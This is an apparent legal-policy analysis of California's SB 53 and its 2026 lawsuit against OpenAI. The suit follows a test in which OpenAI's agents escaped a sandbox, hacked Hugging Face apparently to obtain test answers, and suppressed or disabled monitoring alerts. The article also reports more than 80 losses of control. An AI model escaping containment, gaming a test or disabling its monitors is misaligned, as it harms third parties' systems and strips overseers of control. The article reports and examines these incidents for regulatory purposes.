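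The outcome depends on who should bear the consequences of unclear drafting. Courts often interpret an ambiguous contract against the party that wrote it, which would favour the Midas Project. But they also hesitate to impose penalties under an unclear rule, which would favour OpenAI. It also matters whether the "clarification" materially changed the framework, because OpenAI would then have had to publish the change with a justification within 30 days, whereas it had nothing to publish if it had always read the sentence that way.

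This remains an allegation by a private group. The Attorney General's office would not tell Nolan whether it was investigating. Tyler Johnston, the Midas Project's founder, called the possible violation especially embarrassing because SB 53 requires so little of developers, which can adopt any plan they like as long as they follow it and describe it honestly. If ambiguity proves to be a good defence, the act will require even less of them.

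### Incidents that OpenAI may not have had to report

In July 2026 OpenAI ran an internal test of its models' hacking skills with the usual safety filters switched off. The models were supposed to stay in a sandbox, an environment without internet access. They found a flaw in a service that fetched software for them, used it to reach the internet, and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI tools, apparently to find the answers to the test. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July without knowing who was responsible, and OpenAI took responsibility on 21 July.

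California law did not require OpenAI to report the attack, according to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*, because nobody had died or been injured and because SB 53 excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. The second reason is open to question, since SB 53 exempts only tests designed to provoke a model into deceiving its developer, and OpenAI had designed its test to provoke hacking. If the agents deceived OpenAI's monitors to escape, and this showed a materially greater risk of catastrophe, the state could argue that OpenAI did have to report the attack.

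A later incident fits the act's definition of a critical safety incident better. In October, OpenAI reported that agents it used internally had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). OpenAI may well have also sent the state a formal incident report, but the public cannot check because California keeps such reports confidential.

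KQED noted in July that only OpenAI and Anthropic had publicly disclosed failures to contain their models, and warned against assuming that Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI and others had none. By November, Meta had also said that its AI systems had hacked into places they should not have, according to NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026). Meta's silence that summer was poor evidence of safety, even if it did not yet know about the incidents or they had not yet happened.

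Victims of an intrusion may also learn about it late. *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (IBTimes UK, 2026) describes a lawsuit in which California alleges that OpenAI's models gained access to non-public data on Australian government websites in June 2026. The state also lists foreign government databases containing sensitive health information among the incidents that OpenAI and others identified only after the Hugging Face attack. If both allegations refer to the same intrusion, OpenAI could not have warned Australia for at least two weeks, because it did not yet know what its models had done.

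A duty to report within a fixed time of discovery would not have shortened that part of the delay, because it would apply only once OpenAI had found the intrusion. Such a duty would therefore give a developer with weak monitoring more time than one that watches its agents closely. Data-breach laws would not solve this problem, since they generally require the organisation that lost the data to notify people. A hospital or ministry may not know that anyone has broken in, while the developer whose agent did so can find out from its own logs.

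### California's lawsuit

California sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026. In its *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, the California Attorney General's Office alleges that OpenAI repeatedly assured the public that it monitored its models robustly and tested them in secure sandboxes. The office calls these assurances misleading because, it alleges, OpenAI ignored or missed signs in the weeks before the July attack that agents had already escaped and were misusing other people's systems. The state makes its factual claims "on information and belief", meaning it believes they are true but has not yet proved them.

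After the attack, OpenAI admitted that it had not monitored its agents in ways that its own researchers considered important, NPR reported. That admission is the strongest evidence for the state's case, but whether the earlier statements were misleading still depends on their exact words and on how a reasonable reader would have understood them. METR has told Congress that many frontier developers rely mainly on other AI systems to monitor models during tests, or use written instructions to restrain them, according to CyberScoop's *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (2026). A company could honestly describe the use of AI systems as monitoring, while a member of the public might think the word meant that people were watching.

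The state also alleges that OpenAI did not carry out the continuous monitoring its Preparedness Framework calls for, according to Headwaters Wire's *California sues OpenAI, alleging its AI agents escaped testing and attacked websites* (2026), an AI-assisted news report that draws on the court filing. SB 53 requires OpenAI to follow that framework, but the lawsuit's two claims are instead brought under public nuisance law and California's Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. A breach of SB 53 could in principle count as an "unlawful" practice under the Unfair Competition Law.

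The older law suits this case in several ways. It covers true statements that are likely to deceive the public, as the California Supreme Court confirmed in 2002 in *Kasky v. Nike*, a case about Nike's statements on conditions in its suppliers' factories. It has no exception like SB 53's for reasonable statements made in good faith. It also applies to statements about any danger, whereas SB 53's ban concerns catastrophic risk and compliance with a framework. An attack on another company's servers that injured nobody might not qualify as a catastrophic risk.

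The maximum penalty is $2,500 per violation for each defendant, and California has named two, OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group. If a court counted one violation per incident, 80 incidents would cost them $400,000, a small sum for a company of OpenAI's size. But courts can count each misleading communication instead. In 2022 a California appeals court upheld a penalty of about $302 million against Johnson & Johnson for misleading marketing of surgical mesh, at $1,250 per violation, which implies roughly 240,000 violations. California also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the alleged misconduct, though it may be hard to determine which profits came from unsafe testing.

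OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri said that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major AI lab has identified. He pointed to the technical and independent reports the company had published since July, its stronger safeguards and its new framework for identifying agents that act against instructions, the Associated Press reported. These steps are relevant to whether a court should order further changes, but they do not rebut the claim that earlier statements were misleading. Other developers' failures would not make OpenAI's statements true either.

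### More than 80 losses of control

The state alleges that OpenAI admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. According to NPR, that is more than OpenAI had disclosed publicly or outside researchers had found on their own. OpenAI did not dispute the number in the parts of its statement that news organisations quoted.

CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* reports that Bonta described the Hugging Face attack as one of 80 known incidents. According to IBTimes UK, these are OpenAI's own reports of lost control, not 80 confirmed cyberattacks. Some may have involved an agent opening a web page that it should not have reached. A developer that defines lost control broadly and searches its logs carefully will report a higher total than one that does neither, so the total alone is weak evidence of whether OpenAI is more dangerous than its rivals.

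OpenAI probably had no general duty to publish the total number of incidents. If it described several without suggesting that there were no others, omitting the rest may have been lawful, even though the full number would have given readers a very different picture. If it presented them as the result of a complete review, the list could be a half-truth. The state will have to show which kind of statement OpenAI made.

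Bonta's office served OpenAI with a subpoena, a legal demand for information, on 30 September and alleges that the company "failed to substantially comply", Headwaters Wire reported. The state says it has received publicly available information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders that describe some incidents in general terms. The Los Angeles Times reported in *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) that OpenAI has not answered the office's detailed questions about the incidents. OpenAI says it has engaged constructively and will keep sharing information.

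The state sued 47 days after serving that subpoena, though companies often spend months negotiating what a subpoena covers. OpenAI may have had legitimate reasons to redact details of flaws that hackers could still exploit, but withholding a list of the incidents it had already counted would be harder to justify. Cruise gave its regulator a video of a crash but left the worst part out of the written description, while OpenAI allegedly gave California the total number of incidents without saying what happened in most of them.

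The table sets out which duty might apply to each of these disputes and how much anyone has established.

| Conduct | Duty that might apply | What is known so far |
|---|---|---|
| Releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without extra safeguards | SB 53's duty to follow a published framework | OpenAI relied on its own reading of an ambiguous passage. No official has publicly said whether that reading was right |
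| Describing the monitoring and sandboxes as robust | The Unfair Competition Law, and perhaps SB 53 | OpenAI admitted gaps in its monitoring. That its statements were misleading is an allegation |
| Not publishing all the losses of control | Probably none, unless other statements implied a full account | The state says OpenAI admitted the total |
| Not warning Australia in June | None under SB 53, and OpenAI may not have known | The state alleges the access. Its exact extent is unclear |
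| Giving partial answers to a subpoena | The subpoena itself | The state alleges refusal. OpenAI says it is cooperating |

### What other officials have demanded

On 3 August, fifteen state attorneys general led by Iowa's wrote to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman (Iowa Attorney General's Office, 2026). They told the company to preserve 11 categories of records, including anything on earlier intrusions by its agents and on staff concerns about testing, and warned that a court could impose sanctions if it did not. They relied on press reports that agents had left notes explaining how to escape OpenAI's controls, and that some monitoring had been disconnected in earlier tests. These reports bear on what OpenAI knew, but the letter does not prove them.

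The demand to preserve records is modest, but it could be important because SB 53 does not require a developer to record every test or near miss, so investigators depend on whatever files the company has kept. The letter covers incidents that OpenAI had never made public, and the company would now take a serious legal risk if it destroyed records of them.

Alabama followed with a subpoena, announced on 24 August (Alabama Attorney General's Office, 2026). It defined the incident by reference to OpenAI's blog post as it stood on 6 August, according to The Next Web's *Alabama wants the name of everyone at OpenAI*. Lawyers do this when they expect a page to change. A developer can edit a web page without telling anyone, but a drug company cannot do the same with an application it has filed with the FDA. Officials who rely on what developers publish therefore need to keep dated copies.

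Alabama also asked for the name of everyone at OpenAI who had raised a safety concern. Those employees' emails could show that managers knew about a danger while the company was reassuring the public. But employees may be less willing to put concerns in writing if they expect several state governments to get their names. The 15 attorneys general tried to reduce that risk by demanding that OpenAI not punish anyone for lawful whistleblowing. California alleges that the company discouraged employees from speaking up.

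Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine developers of general-purpose AI models for negligently giving it incomplete answers. If a developer responded to the Commission as California says OpenAI responded to its subpoena, the Commission could fine the developer for that response alone. California has to ask a court to enforce its subpoena or, as it has done here, add the refusal to a wider lawsuit.

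The AI Act requires officials to protect trade secrets and other confidential information in developers' replies to the Commission's requests, so a developer could satisfy the Commission without the public learning anything new about its incidents. Other regulators might not learn about them either, unless the Commission shares the replies.
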